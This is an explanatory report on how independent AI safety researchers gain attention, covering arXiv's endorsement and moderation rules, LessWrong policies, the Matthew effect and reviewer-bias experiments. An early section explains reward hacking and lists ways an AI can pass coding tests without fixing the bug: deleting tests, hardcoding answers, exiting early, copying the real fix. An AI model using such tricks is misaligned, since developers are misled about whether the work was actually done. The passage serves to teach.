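# How Independent AI Safety Researchers Get Noticed, and How Technical AI Safety Is Explained to Non-Specialists

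## Independent researchers, their audiences and what being noticed means

AI safety is a field of research that aims to prevent or reduce the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) treats this as the simplest account of the field, but argues that it fits poorly with how many AI safety researchers and organisations describe their work. This is probably partly because the field took shape in the mid-2010s around one problem, alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces that focus to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI as a threat to human existence, and records the later complaint that it sidelined AI's wider social effects. Researchers have since used the term more broadly. Technical AI safety is the part of the field that deals with how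 developers train AI systems, test them and look inside them.

Reward hacking is a typical technical idea from the field, and a fairly easy one. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries something, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. But the scoring rule only approximates what the developers want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward".

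Programming exercises show how this happens. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The builders of an exercise take a public software project, wind it back to a point before somebody fixed a particular bug, and give the system a description of the bug. They hold back a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and the system gets its reward if the tests pass at the end. The system can earn that reward by repairing the bug, but it can also delete or rewrite the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or make the program quit early and report success. And since builders usually copy the whole project before winding it back, the system may be able to find the real fix in the copy. All of these tricks can earn the full reward without any reasoning about the bug, and training then reinforces them just as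 it would reinforce actually repairing it.

An independent researcher works on problems like this without a job at a university, company or research institute, often on savings or a small grant. Such a person lacks institutional credibility, which is the trust a reader gives a work because of its author's employer, degree, record or co-authors, before judging its content. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), the sociologist Robert Merton retells a case from genetics. J. B. S. Haldane had an Indian student, S. K. Roy, who ran important experiments on improving strains of rice. Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95 per cent of the credit. Roy had no doctorate, so Haldane expected colleagues to disagree. He wrote that they would conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it".

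### A field that began outside universities

AI safety is an odd place for this problem to arise, because the field's founders were mostly outsiders. Yudkowsky set up what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and did much of his persuading through online essays and LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit his writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. Academics came in gradually. In 2003 Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published his thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley. Meanwhile, companies such as DeepMind had begun to employ safety researchers, and non-profits such as Redwood Research and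 Apollo Research followed. Even so, the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the field as "very fringe". That has changed, and the second International AI Safety Report (2026), chaired by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, brought together more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

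The outsiders built their own institutions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a community that grew from the early 2000s and is held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed told Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) that the community has its "own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims". It also relies heavily on trust and reputation, according to the summary of the same study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). A newcomer may therefore need a university post less than they would in physics, and personal contacts more.

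### The channels

Researchers reach readers through several channels. arXiv is a public server for preprints, which are papers released before peer review, and it can require an established author to vouch for a new one. Machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML choose papers by peer review, and double-blind review hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other. LessWrong is a forum where many alignment researchers post and debate work, and the Alignment Forum is its smaller, more selective companion for technical posts. Fellowships such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pair newcomers with experienced mentors for a limited time. Authors also announce papers in short posts on social media, mainly X (formerly Twitter), and hope that people with large followings share them. Video makers explain the ideas to people who don't read preprints, and others brief lawmakers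 and officials in person.

An unknown author who waits for a conference to accept a paper before promoting it may find that researchers are no longer discussing its topic. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and Adam Gleave of the non-profit FAR.AI said that people have usually already seen the big conference papers on Twitter.

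### Two audiences and four ways to fail

These channels reach two audiences. Specialists have training in machine learning and can check a claim, given enough time. The lay audience is readers, viewers and officials without that training. Work can fail with either audience at four successive stages: people may not open it, may not trust it, may not understand it, or may not act on it.

Most people in a field never open most of its research papers, including those by researchers with good jobs. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) cites studies of what scientists read. An individual chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. In psychology, about half of the research reports in the core journals were read or skimmed by 1 per cent or less of a sample of psychologists in the first couple of months, and no report was read by much more than 7 per cent.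 These figures come from printed journals in the 1960s, so they are a poor guide to exact rates today, but they cover articles that had already passed an editor. A preprint by a stranger presumably gets even fewer readers. With lay audiences, what goes unopened is more often a video or an email to a legislator's office than the paper itself.

Institutional credibility has its largest effect on trust. A specialist who has opened a paper must decide within a minute or so whether to spend an hour on it. Alex Altair, himself an independent researcher, told Transformer while choosing people for a new team that an unfamiliar applicant needs extra vetting, because that applicant is "literally a random person from the internet". He was talking about applicants, but specialists seem to judge unfamiliar papers in much the same way. A lay reader cannot check the argument however long she spends on it,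 so her trust has to rest on who is speaking and who vouches for them.

Readers can also accept that a work is serious and still not follow it. When someone posted the abstract and introduction of the study by Ahmed and colleagues on LessWrong, the kind of forum the study describes, one reader replied that the text was hard to read and that they "had trouble finding the actual main takeaway". People outside the field have more difficulty. A specialist who reads about reward hacking wants to know which loophole the system used, because fixing a bad scoring rule is different from removing an answer left accessible in the exercise. A lay reader may first need an explanation of what a software test is.

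Specialists act on a work by replying to it, citing it, building on it, or funding or hiring its author. Lay people act by changing their minds, telling somebody else or, if they are legislators, drafting a bill. A person can follow the account of reward hacking, agree that it is worrying, and still see nothing in particular to do about it.

The four failures need not come in that order. Viewers can trust and act on a message they barely understand, and a careful specialist may trust a result only after understanding it. This complicates measuring notice, because the common measures capture different things. A view count shows that people opened something, while a quiz can show that they understood it. Citations look like evidence of action, and *Top performers and top journals* (2026) observes that academics often use them as a stand-in for quality, but an author can cite a paper without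 reading it closely. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) hypothesizes that this happens more to low-status papers, which would then collect citations without influencing anyone much.

### The Matthew effect

Merton's explanation of why fame attracts more fame rests mainly on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman conducted with Nobel laureates in the early 1960s. The laureates repeatedly told her that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and that unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. Merton named this pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. He later conceded that he had drawn on Zuckerman's material so heavily that she should have been a co-author of the 1968 paper. The laureates saw the effect mostly in joint papers by scientists of unequal reputation, and in cases where two scientists of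 different rank made the same discovery independently. These cases are useful because the work is roughly the same on both sides, so a difference in credit cannot simply reflect a difference in quality.

For an independent researcher, the part of Merton's argument about attention matters more than the part about credit, because work has to be noticed before it can be credited. Merton hypothesised that a contribution is more visible to other scientists when a high-ranking scientist introduces it. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, it might go unrecognised ("Nobody reads it"), but if he put his name on, the student would get too little credit. Merton acknowledged that his quantitative evidence on this point was thin. In survey data on physicists, Nobel laureates had a visibility score of 85 and other members of the US National Academy of Sciences a score of 72.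 But the scores measured how well other physicists knew a person's whole output, so they cannot show that fame got any particular paper read.

Merton thought the effect was unfair to unknown scientists but might help new findings spread, since people who can read only a sliver of the literature need some way to choose. One could also argue that if work by established authors is better on average, choosing by name is a sensible policy for a busy reader, even though it reliably misses good papers by unknown authors. The harm falls on those authors, and readers hardly notice it.

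Small early differences then grow, because recognition brings better facilities, which make the next piece of work easier, which brings more recognition. Merton called this cumulative advantage and thought the gap widens until other processes counteract it. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2009) lists evidence of the effect among people, institutions and countries, and in funding, where German and Australian physicists who already had grants were more likely to get further ones. But physicists with grants may also be better physicists, so the effect is hard to isolate. Status bias in the strict sense means judging the same work more favourably when its author is prominent. To test for it, a researcher has to keep the work the same and change only the author's name.

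### What different kinds of study can establish

A randomised trial can estimate the effect of promotion by letting chance decide which papers get it. Suppose researchers take 200 new preprints and toss a coin for each to decide whether to promote it on social media. The promoted papers will be better than the rest only by luck, and luck matters less as the number of papers grows. The average citation count of the promoted papers minus that of the rest therefore estimates what promotion did. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of this estimate, is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is the spread of citations within a group and n is the number of papers in it. A few papers collect so many citations that s is large. With 100 papers in each group and a spread of 30 citations, the standard error is about 4.2, and the trial would usually miss a true gain of four citations. Even a sound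 trial can settle little about other settings. Promotion that works for surgeons at known hospitals may not work for a self-funded author writing about reward hacking.

Researchers often can't assign treatment at random, so they use a matched comparison, which sets each treated case beside a similar untreated one. The biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby found an unusually close match in their own work. They wrote two papers together, published them back to back in the same journal issue, and took turns as senior author. Hubby's paper gathered about 310 citations, while Lewontin's gathered 525. Lewontin was better known to the geneticists they were writing for, and the pair considered the gap a clear case of the Matthew effect. They may be right, but Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of using it, and results may draw more citations. The comparison can't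 rule this out, because matching controls only for the differences that researchers match on.

The most troublesome remaining explanation is the selection effect, a difference that arises from who was chosen or who chose to take part. For example, a fellowship might admit 100 of 1,000 applicants and find a year later that 60 per cent of the fellows have published a paper, compared with 20 per cent of the applicants it rejected. The training might account for the whole gap, or the selectors might be good at spotting people who were about to publish anyway. Comparing the fellows with applicants who just missed a place would narrow the range of answers, but it would not account for anything the selectors noticed and didn't record.

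In a before-and-after survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after a video, course or briefing. The results can show that answers changed, but without a comparison group that watched something else, they cannot show why. Events in the news may have influenced people in the meantime, people may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, or those who disliked the video may have skipped the second survey. Answers given five minutes afterwards are also weak evidence of what people will think months later.

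Self-reports are people's own accounts of what happened to them or what they achieved, from a researcher's story of finding a first mentor to a video maker's viewing figures. They can show that a route exists and what it was like to take it, but they are poor evidence of how often it works, because people who gave up seldom write about it. Merton's laureates were giving self-reports, and he argued that they deserved belief because they had benefited from the effect they described rather than suffered from it. That answers the suspicion that they spoke out of resentment, but their accounts still leave out the experience of people who never won anything. In Zuckerman's interviews, one laureate recalled a man who had an idea, couldn't find anyone to run the experiment, and watched others win the Nobel Prize for it. "He's a footnote", the laureate said, and the interviews don't include the man's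 own account.

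## Posting rules on arXiv, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

The first people to look at an independent researcher's paper are often the volunteers who decide whether a website will post it. arXiv tightened its rules at least four times between October 2025 and October 2026, chiefly because language models have made it easy to produce text that looks like research. LessWrong has handled the same problem differently.

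### Getting a first paper onto arXiv

A self-funded researcher can register an arXiv account without anyone's help, but according to arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, a new user may have to find an endorser. The guidelines also ask for "topical and refereeable scientific contributions", meaning papers that fit one of arXiv's subjects and that a referee could assess.

A researcher starts a submission and picks a category, such as artificial intelligence, and arXiv emails her an endorsement request to pass on. *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's help page for mathematicians, explains the next steps. She looks for related papers on arXiv, preferably ones she has cited. A link at the bottom of each abstract page shows which authors can endorse. She forwards the request to one of them and can attach her draft. arXiv prefers that she ask someone she knows personally, and it tells authors not to email many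 endorsers at once or pester the same one. She needs only one endorsement for that category.

An endorser must have a certain number of papers in the same area, submitted between three months and five years ago. Endorsers should know the author or see the paper, and they check that it belongs to the subject. They don't need to read it closely or verify the results, but they should refuse an author who doesn't know the basic facts of the field. They can also record a formal refusal, which arXiv keeps private.

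Endorsers can also ignore a request, which is probably the larger problem for a stranger. One astronomer who gets many requests has publicly stated a policy of refusing them all, however good the paper, because there isn't time to sort through them. Another arXiv author requires the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review before deciding.

An endorsement only gives her permission to submit. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject then look at the paper before it becomes public. They can move it to another category, hold it or decline it. They may decline a paper if they think it lacks originality or significance, or if it is carelessly prepared. They may also decline course projects and research proposals, which is awkward for newcomers to AI safety, who often introduce themselves with a research plan. Moderators don't give feedback. She can appeal, but arXiv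 sometimes asks that a conventional journal accept the paper first. It also warns authors it has turned down to expect closer scrutiny next time.

If the paper is accepted, arXiv announces it and emails her. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, the paper gets its identifier only when it is announced, and arXiv cannot backdate it. A long hold therefore delays the public date of her result, which matters if someone else is about to post the same finding.

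### The change of January 2026

For years, arXiv automatically endorsed most people with a university email address, so they didn't have to find an endorser. It stopped doing this for mathematics on 10 December 2025 and for every other subject on 21 January 2026. A first-time submitter now qualifies automatically only with both an institutional address and an earlier paper in the same section, usually one that a co-author submitted. Some general descriptions of arXiv still give the old rule.

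arXiv made the change because of fraudulent submissions. According to Library Learning Space (2026), summarising a report in *Science*, the astronomer Ralph Wijers, then chair of the editorial council, said that their number was rising and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. He wanted to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish to get themselves started.

arXiv's change made posting harder for newcomers at universities and companies, who could previously post on the strength of an institutional email address. Independents without such an address needed an endorser in 2025 and still need one, so the formal gap between the two groups has, if anything, narrowed. Many readers mistakenly took the change as a blow to independents. A Hacker News commenter, mindcrime, supported arXiv's reasons but was distressed at how much harder a first submission would become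 for people outside formal academia.

The commenter may still be right about what happens in practice. A doctoral student who loses the shortcut can ask her supervisor, which takes five minutes. An independent has to write to strangers, who now also receive requests from affiliated newcomers, so more of them may start refusing all requests. Some independents had an old university address that still worked, and they lose the shortcut too. *Math Endorsement* also says that authors with an earlier paper need an institutional email for automatic endorsement, so an independent who has co-authored a paper with a professor may still have to find an endorser.

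The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, who used the records of about three million arXiv papers. Wang counted, for each of 143 subcategories and each week from July 2024 to mid-April 2026, how many people were submitting to arXiv for the first time ever. Before and after the change together, they made up about a fifth of submissions in the average subcategory and week. The main model is

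ln E[Y] = β·Post + (subcategory baseline) + (month baseline) + ln(Total),

where Y is the number of first-time submitters in a subcategory in one week, Post is 1 once the new rule applies there and 0 before, and Total is all submissions to that subcategory in the same week. The percentage change due to the rule is then e^β − 1. Wang estimates a fall of about 13 per cent, which corresponds to a β of roughly −0.14.

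The fall varied widely by field. Wang measured how closely connected each subcategory was by its average degree, which is the average number of co-authors each author had within it. This ranged from 1.28 in some theoretical specialties to more than 930 in experimental physics, where papers can have thousands of authors. In sparsely connected fields such as economics and quantitative biology, nearly half of the expected newcomers failed to appear, while the number in physics hardly changed. Wang attributes the difference to newcomers in closely connected fields already working near several people who can endorse them.

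Wang's data can't show whether independents, the least connected researchers, suffered most. Wang counts newcomers by subject and doesn't separate those with employers from those without, so a university economist who writes alone would look the same as a self-funded one.

The 13 per cent estimate is also probably less certain than a single figure suggests, though the drop may well be real. Because the model compares newcomers with total submissions, a burst of extra papers from established authors would push the estimate down even if just as many newcomers arrived. Every subject was under the new rule from February, and the month baselines absorb any change that all subjects share, so the main estimate depends heavily on a few weeks in December and January. Wang checks it in other ways, such as comparing mathematics with subjects that had not yet adopted the rule.

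Some of the newcomers missing from arXiv seem to have posted elsewhere. Wang compared arXiv with bioRxiv, a biology preprint server whose rules stayed the same, and concluded that researchers had probably changed where they posted rather than stopped working. Biologists can use bioRxiv, but AI safety researchers have no equally close substitute for arXiv. LessWrong reaches many alignment researchers but fewer machine learning specialists.

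### Review and position papers

arXiv's computer science section also restricts review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that the section would consider these papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. arXiv described this as a change in moderation practice, not policy, but the effect on authors is much the same. 404 Media reported that arXiv made the change because of an onslaught of AI-generated papers, particularly in computer science.

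This matters for AI safety because much of the field's work is conceptual. If our researcher writes up her count of deleted tests, the rule doesn't apply, because that is an ordinary research paper with data. But she might instead argue that any scoring rule simple enough to automate will leave room for reward hacking, and that developers should therefore stop relying on scores alone. A moderator could reasonably call that a position paper, since it reports no experiment. She would then have to get it accepted at a conference first, which takes at least about three months. During that time, a university researcher with the same argument can circulate it among colleagues and give talks, while an independent researcher may have nobody to send it to.

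The boundary between theory and opinion is also unclear. A paper that defines deception in AI systems and derives a few consequences might count as either, depending on the moderator. Authors who can follow a standard format have an advantage, but conceptual safety work often has no standard format.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested arXiv's reasoning about which papers to target, because the announcement had offered no figures. They used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract into reviews (a label that included surveys and position papers) and everything else. They then applied two existing methods to estimate how much of each group a language model had written. The first method looks at which adjectives a group of papers uses, and the second is a commercial detector called Pangram.

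Both methods supported part of arXiv's case, finding a higher AI-generated share among reviews than among other papers. For computer science papers from 2025, the adjective method put the share at 28.2 per cent for reviews and 18.9 per cent for other papers, while Pangram put it at 43.3 and 23.3 per cent. These estimates differ considerably, and the adjective method had to be corrected after it flagged 13.1 per cent of review papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

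However, reviews are a small minority of computer science papers. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that almost six times as many AI-generated papers fall outside the restricted types as inside them, so the rule doesn't cover most AI-generated papers. arXiv could reply that a weak survey takes as long to moderate as a weak experiment and is easier to generate, so a rule against surveys is still worth having if it is easy to apply. Even if that is right, the rule affects some fields much more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classed 49.2 per cent of papers in Computers and Society as reviews, compared with 15.8 per cent in Artificial Intelligence, 5.7 per cent in Machine Learning and 2.4 per cent in Computer Vision. They also found much higher rates of review papers in some topics, including safety.

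They conclude that arXiv's Computers and Society category could lose half its papers. This figure is best read as an upper limit, because authors can still post a review once a journal or conference has accepted it, and some of the papers counted may already have been accepted. Still, work on AI governance and broader arguments about risk often belong in that category, while an experiment on a neural network usually goes to Machine Learning. Newcomers who can run experiments therefore face a much lower barrier than those who are good at arguments.

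### Unchecked AI text and the monthly limit

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their submission contained incontrovertible evidence that they had not checked a language model's output. 404 Media reported that his examples included references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes or a note to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. After the ban, arXiv will take further papers from these authors only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

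arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a slightly gentler version to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv demands peer-reviewed work in some cases, depending on the offence. Typically the restriction ends after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers, and it normally holds all co-authors responsible together.

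arXiv still allows authors to use language models if they report significant use and take responsibility for the result. A careful newcomer who opens every reference she cites has little to fear from the ban. If she is banned, though, the peer review required afterwards will probably be a bigger obstacle for her than for an author who already submits papers to conferences.

*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that research integrity experts broadly approved of the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. The Next Web pointed out that the rule catches people who didn't read their own papers but misses those who use a model to write something fluent, plausible and wrong. Such submissions take moderators the most time because they have no obvious flaws.

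*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) cites arXiv's own monthly figures, which show 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. In September 2026, arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 submissions. The Russian news site The Insider reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years, while the other categories doubled. Much AI safety research goes to that category, so its authors are queueing in the most crowded part of the site.

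These counts of submitted papers don't show how many were AI-generated or bad. Honest authors also write faster with AI tools, as Boboris acknowledges. But Dietterich said in a statement quoted by The Insider that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has therefore allowed each author two new submissions per calendar month, with at most three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit because moderators spend time on them too. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so a team of five could submit ten papers a month by taking turns, while someone working alone can submit only two. But few careful researchers finish more than two papers a month, and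 limiting prolific submitters may shorten the queue for everyone else.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong does not require an endorser or an institutional address. Its moderators review a new user's first post or comment before it becomes public, and they reject many. They have applied a stricter standard to newcomers writing about AI since the surge of interest that followed ChatGPT. Since 2023 they have listed rejected posts on a public page, usually with a short reason. Authors can therefore learn more about a rejection than arXiv would tell them, and anyone can check the moderators' judgement.

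The moderators have a standard rejection note for posts that do little more than link to a paper on an open repository. In it they explain that such posts from new users have usually turned out to be confused theories or AI-generated speculation. They admit that the paper may be good, but say that they can't spend hours checking every newcomer's theory and that readers seldom follow a link from someone they don't know. A newcomer with a paper on arXiv would do better to write out its main argument in the post than to just link to it.

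Approved users still face automatic rate limits. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, the votes add up to a score called karma, and the software restricts how often people with low or negative karma can write. This slows down bad contributors without a moderator having to intervene, but it also gives someone whose first post is voted down fewer chances to recover. Readers may vote a post down because it is wrong or because it ignores the community's vocabulary and habits.

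In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators published a policy on AI-written text that is stricter than arXiv's. They don't want unedited or lightly edited output from a language model. Authors may use one as an assistant if they add significant value and vouch for everything in the result. The moderators suggest spending at least one minute per 50 words, or half an hour for a 1,500-word post. They also tell authors to avoid the typical AI assistant style. This rule is easy to apply because a moderator can see style at a glance, but it puts some honest people at risk. A researcher who thinks in Portuguese and has a model polish her English may sound like a machine even though every idea is her own. The moderators said at the time that they might revise the policy.

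The Alignment Forum is harder to enter because only members can post there directly. Everything posted there also appears on LessWrong. Non-members usually post on LessWrong and hope that a member or moderator will promote the post to the Alignment Forum. Membership generally goes to people whose alignment work existing members already value. As with arXiv's endorsement, an insider has to vouch for an outsider, but here that happens after the work is public and other readers have commented on it, so newcomers don't need to find a willing stranger before anyone can read their work.

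### How much good work the rules keep out

Moderators defend the rules by pointing to their limited time. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's rejection rate has climbed and that the number of papers held back for checking has climbed faster, which puts "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. At an hour each, the papers submitted in September 2026 alone would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. Moderators therefore have to use quick signs of seriousness, such as an endorsement or an institutional address. Busy readers choose papers by the author's name for the same reason.

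Newcomers object that the quick signs measure connections. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that endorsement puts some groups at a structural disadvantage. It proposes a provisional route in which arXiv would internally review papers from people who have no endorser. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and according to the letter, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The proposal would be fair to outsiders, but it would return the work to the people who are short of time. arXiv says that those who can't find an endorser can still use their own websites or submit to journals.

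Settling the dispute would require knowing how many good papers the rules exclude. This is the number of submissions multiplied by the share that moderators decline and by the share of declined papers that specialists would have found worth reading. arXiv publishes the number of submissions. Sigurðsson says that the share declined is rising but gives no figure, and the share of those worth reading is unknown. Suppose moderators declined 5 per cent of 40,000 submissions in a month, which is 2,000 papers. The rules would exclude 20 good papers if one in a hundred of these were good, or 200 if one in ten were, and the published rules are compatible with both numbers.

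The formula also leaves out people who never submitted anything because they never found an endorser. Wang's study gives an idea of how many newcomers were missing after January 2026, but not of how many were cranks and how many were researchers like Roy.

LessWrong has a public list of rejected posts, which allows a better test. A researcher could mix 200 randomly chosen rejected posts with accepted first posts, remove the names, and ask alignment specialists to rate them all without knowing which had been rejected. The share of rejected posts that scored as well as a typical accepted one would be a fair estimate of g for that site. arXiv keeps its declined submissions confidential, so only arXiv could run the same test there.

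## Experiments on how an author's reputation affects reviewers

Journals and conferences control what their reviewers see, so they can test for status bias by changing only the name on a paper. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1980s, mostly in economics, medicine and computer science. Hardly any of these researchers analyzed authors without an employer separately, so independent AI safety researchers have to extrapolate from results for people who were usually better placed.

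### A Nobel laureate and his co-author

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career research associate with 42. Because both worked at Chapman University, their employer could not explain a difference in treatment. They had kept the paper offline, so reviewers could not find its authors by searching for the title.

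The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. Some reviewers got an anonymous invitation and then a manuscript that showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Others saw one of the two names in both the invitation and the manuscript. Each version showed at most one name, labelled "corresponding author", so nobody saw a false name.

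| Name the reviewer saw | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, on the manuscript only | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| No name | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua, on the manuscript only | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Smith, in the invitation too | 19% | 30% | 36% | 15% |
| Inoua, in the invitation too | 52% | 30% | 15% | 4% |

Among reviewers whose invitation named no author, 23 per cent recommended rejection when the manuscript carried Smith's name, 48 per cent when it carried no name, and 65 per cent when it carried Inoua's. Inoua's name therefore raised the rejection rate by 17 percentage points compared with no name. With about 100 reports in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that increase is roughly 4 to 30 points, so it is more certain that there was a penalty than how large it was.

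Differences like these grow when a paper has several reviewers. Suppose an editor asks two people and rejects the paper if either recommends rejection. The paper would pass 60 per cent of the time under Smith's name, 27 per cent with no name and 12 per cent under Inoua's. At this journal, a paper that passed the first round had a 93 per cent chance of eventual publication.

Reviewers who saw Smith's name gave higher marks even to the figures and tables. They could judge these for themselves, whereas a reviewer who can't fully check an economic model might reasonably treat Smith's record as evidence that it is sound. Huber and colleagues suspect a halo effect, where a good impression of one thing improves how people judge related things, though they can't confirm this from their data.

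The invitations produced a more encouraging result for unknown authors. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Those who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were also milder than those who saw it only later, perhaps because people who mind an unfamiliar name decline the invitation. This group recommended rejection 52 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from the 48 per cent for the anonymous paper. But the comparison is imprecise, and Inoua's true disadvantage when the invitation named Inoua could be as large as 17 percentage points.

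The experiment used one paper in one field, and reviewers had to agree to take part in a study before they could read the paper. Huber and colleagues also point out that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so some of the gap could come from racial bias. Unlike an independent researcher, Inoua had a university affiliation, so the experiment measured what fame adds for someone who already has a respectable employer. A self-funded author could do better or worse than Inoua did.

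### Earlier journal experiments

Most of the earlier experiments found that a famous name helps a paper, but their results differ on the penalty for an unknown one. Okike and colleagues (2016) wrote a fake orthopaedics paper, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors and collected reports from 119 reviewers. Reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend acceptance, but the experiment had no unknown author for comparison.

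Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 psychology articles from good journals, replaced the authors and their institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it. The journals recognized three of the articles and rejected eight of the other nine. Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any articles under the original names, and journals might have rejected many of those too, because different reviewers disagree. The experiment therefore doesn't prove bias, though people often cite it as proof.

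Rebecca Blank's experiment (1991) suggests that anonymity does not always help outsiders. For two years, the *American Economic Review* randomly chose whether each submission's reviewers could see the author's name. According to Huber and colleagues, authors at top and low-ranked departments did about equally well either way, but those at middling institutions or outside academia did better when reviewers could see their names. Yim, Nadan and colleagues (2022), in *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics*, note that the differences by rank of institution were only marginally significant. Economists outside academia often work for central banks or government departments, which reviewers may well respect, so they are a poor comparison for an independent researcher living on savings.

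### Hiding names at computer science conferences

An independent researcher who writes about reward hacking will probably submit her paper to a machine learning conference. Reviewers there have to review several papers by the same deadline, and a tired reviewer may rely on the author's reputation more than one who has a month to read a single manuscript.

At the 2017 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin had four reviewers read each paper, two of whom could see who wrote it. Both pairs judged the same papers, so differences in quality between papers could not explain the result. Yim and colleagues report that reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors (by a factor of 1.63), and papers from top universities (1.58) and top companies (2.10). If these factors multiply the odds, as such estimates usually do, a paper's 40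 per cent chance of a favourable review would rise to about 52 per cent with a famous author and 58 per cent with a top company.

When reviewers bid for papers before the reviewing began, those who could see the names bid for fewer papers and favoured ones from top universities and companies. This makes the main result slightly less certain, because the same paper may have gone to different kinds of reviewer in the two groups. The trial also measured reviewers' recommendations, and the conference's final decisions might have differed less.

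Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, studied how review scores changed when the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. ICLR publishes its reviews, and Sun and colleagues used records of 5,027 submissions, sorting each year's papers into thirds by how often other researchers had cited their authors. After the change, scores fell significantly for the third with the most-cited authors but didn't change significantly for the other two.

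The conference was accepting about half of its submissions at the time, and most papers by leading authors were good enough to get in without the bonus, so acceptance rates hardly changed and unknown authors didn't gain places. Sun and colleagues first looked for a steady change across all levels of prestige and found none, so the result for the top third needs some caution. It is more credible because nothing similar appeared between 2018 and 2019, when the rule stayed the same.

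They also found that the papers ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations within two years than those it rejected in 2017. The 2018 reviewers, who couldn't see authors' names, may have been better at spotting weak work. But Sun and colleagues mention that these reviewers may have been harder on novel ideas. Novel papers tend to gather citations slowly, so rejecting more of them would also lower the count. Seeing an eminent author's name can persuade reviewers to take a risk on a strange idea, which can't happen when names are hidden.

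Seeber and Bacchelli (2017), in *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, compared 71 computer science conferences and found fewer papers by newcomers where reviewers could see authors' names. According to Yim and colleagues, the share of newcomers was about twice as high at conferences that hid names. The difference was largest for experienced researchers who were new to the conference, and it disappeared for people who were new to computer science. The study can't establish what caused the difference, because conferences that hide names also differ in other ways. It gives first-time authors little reason to expect that anonymity alone will get their papers accepted.

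### Ratings at ICLR 2026

In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the website that ICLR and several other conferences use for reviewing, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers. Some people then called for fully open review. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how this would affect authors, using more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026.

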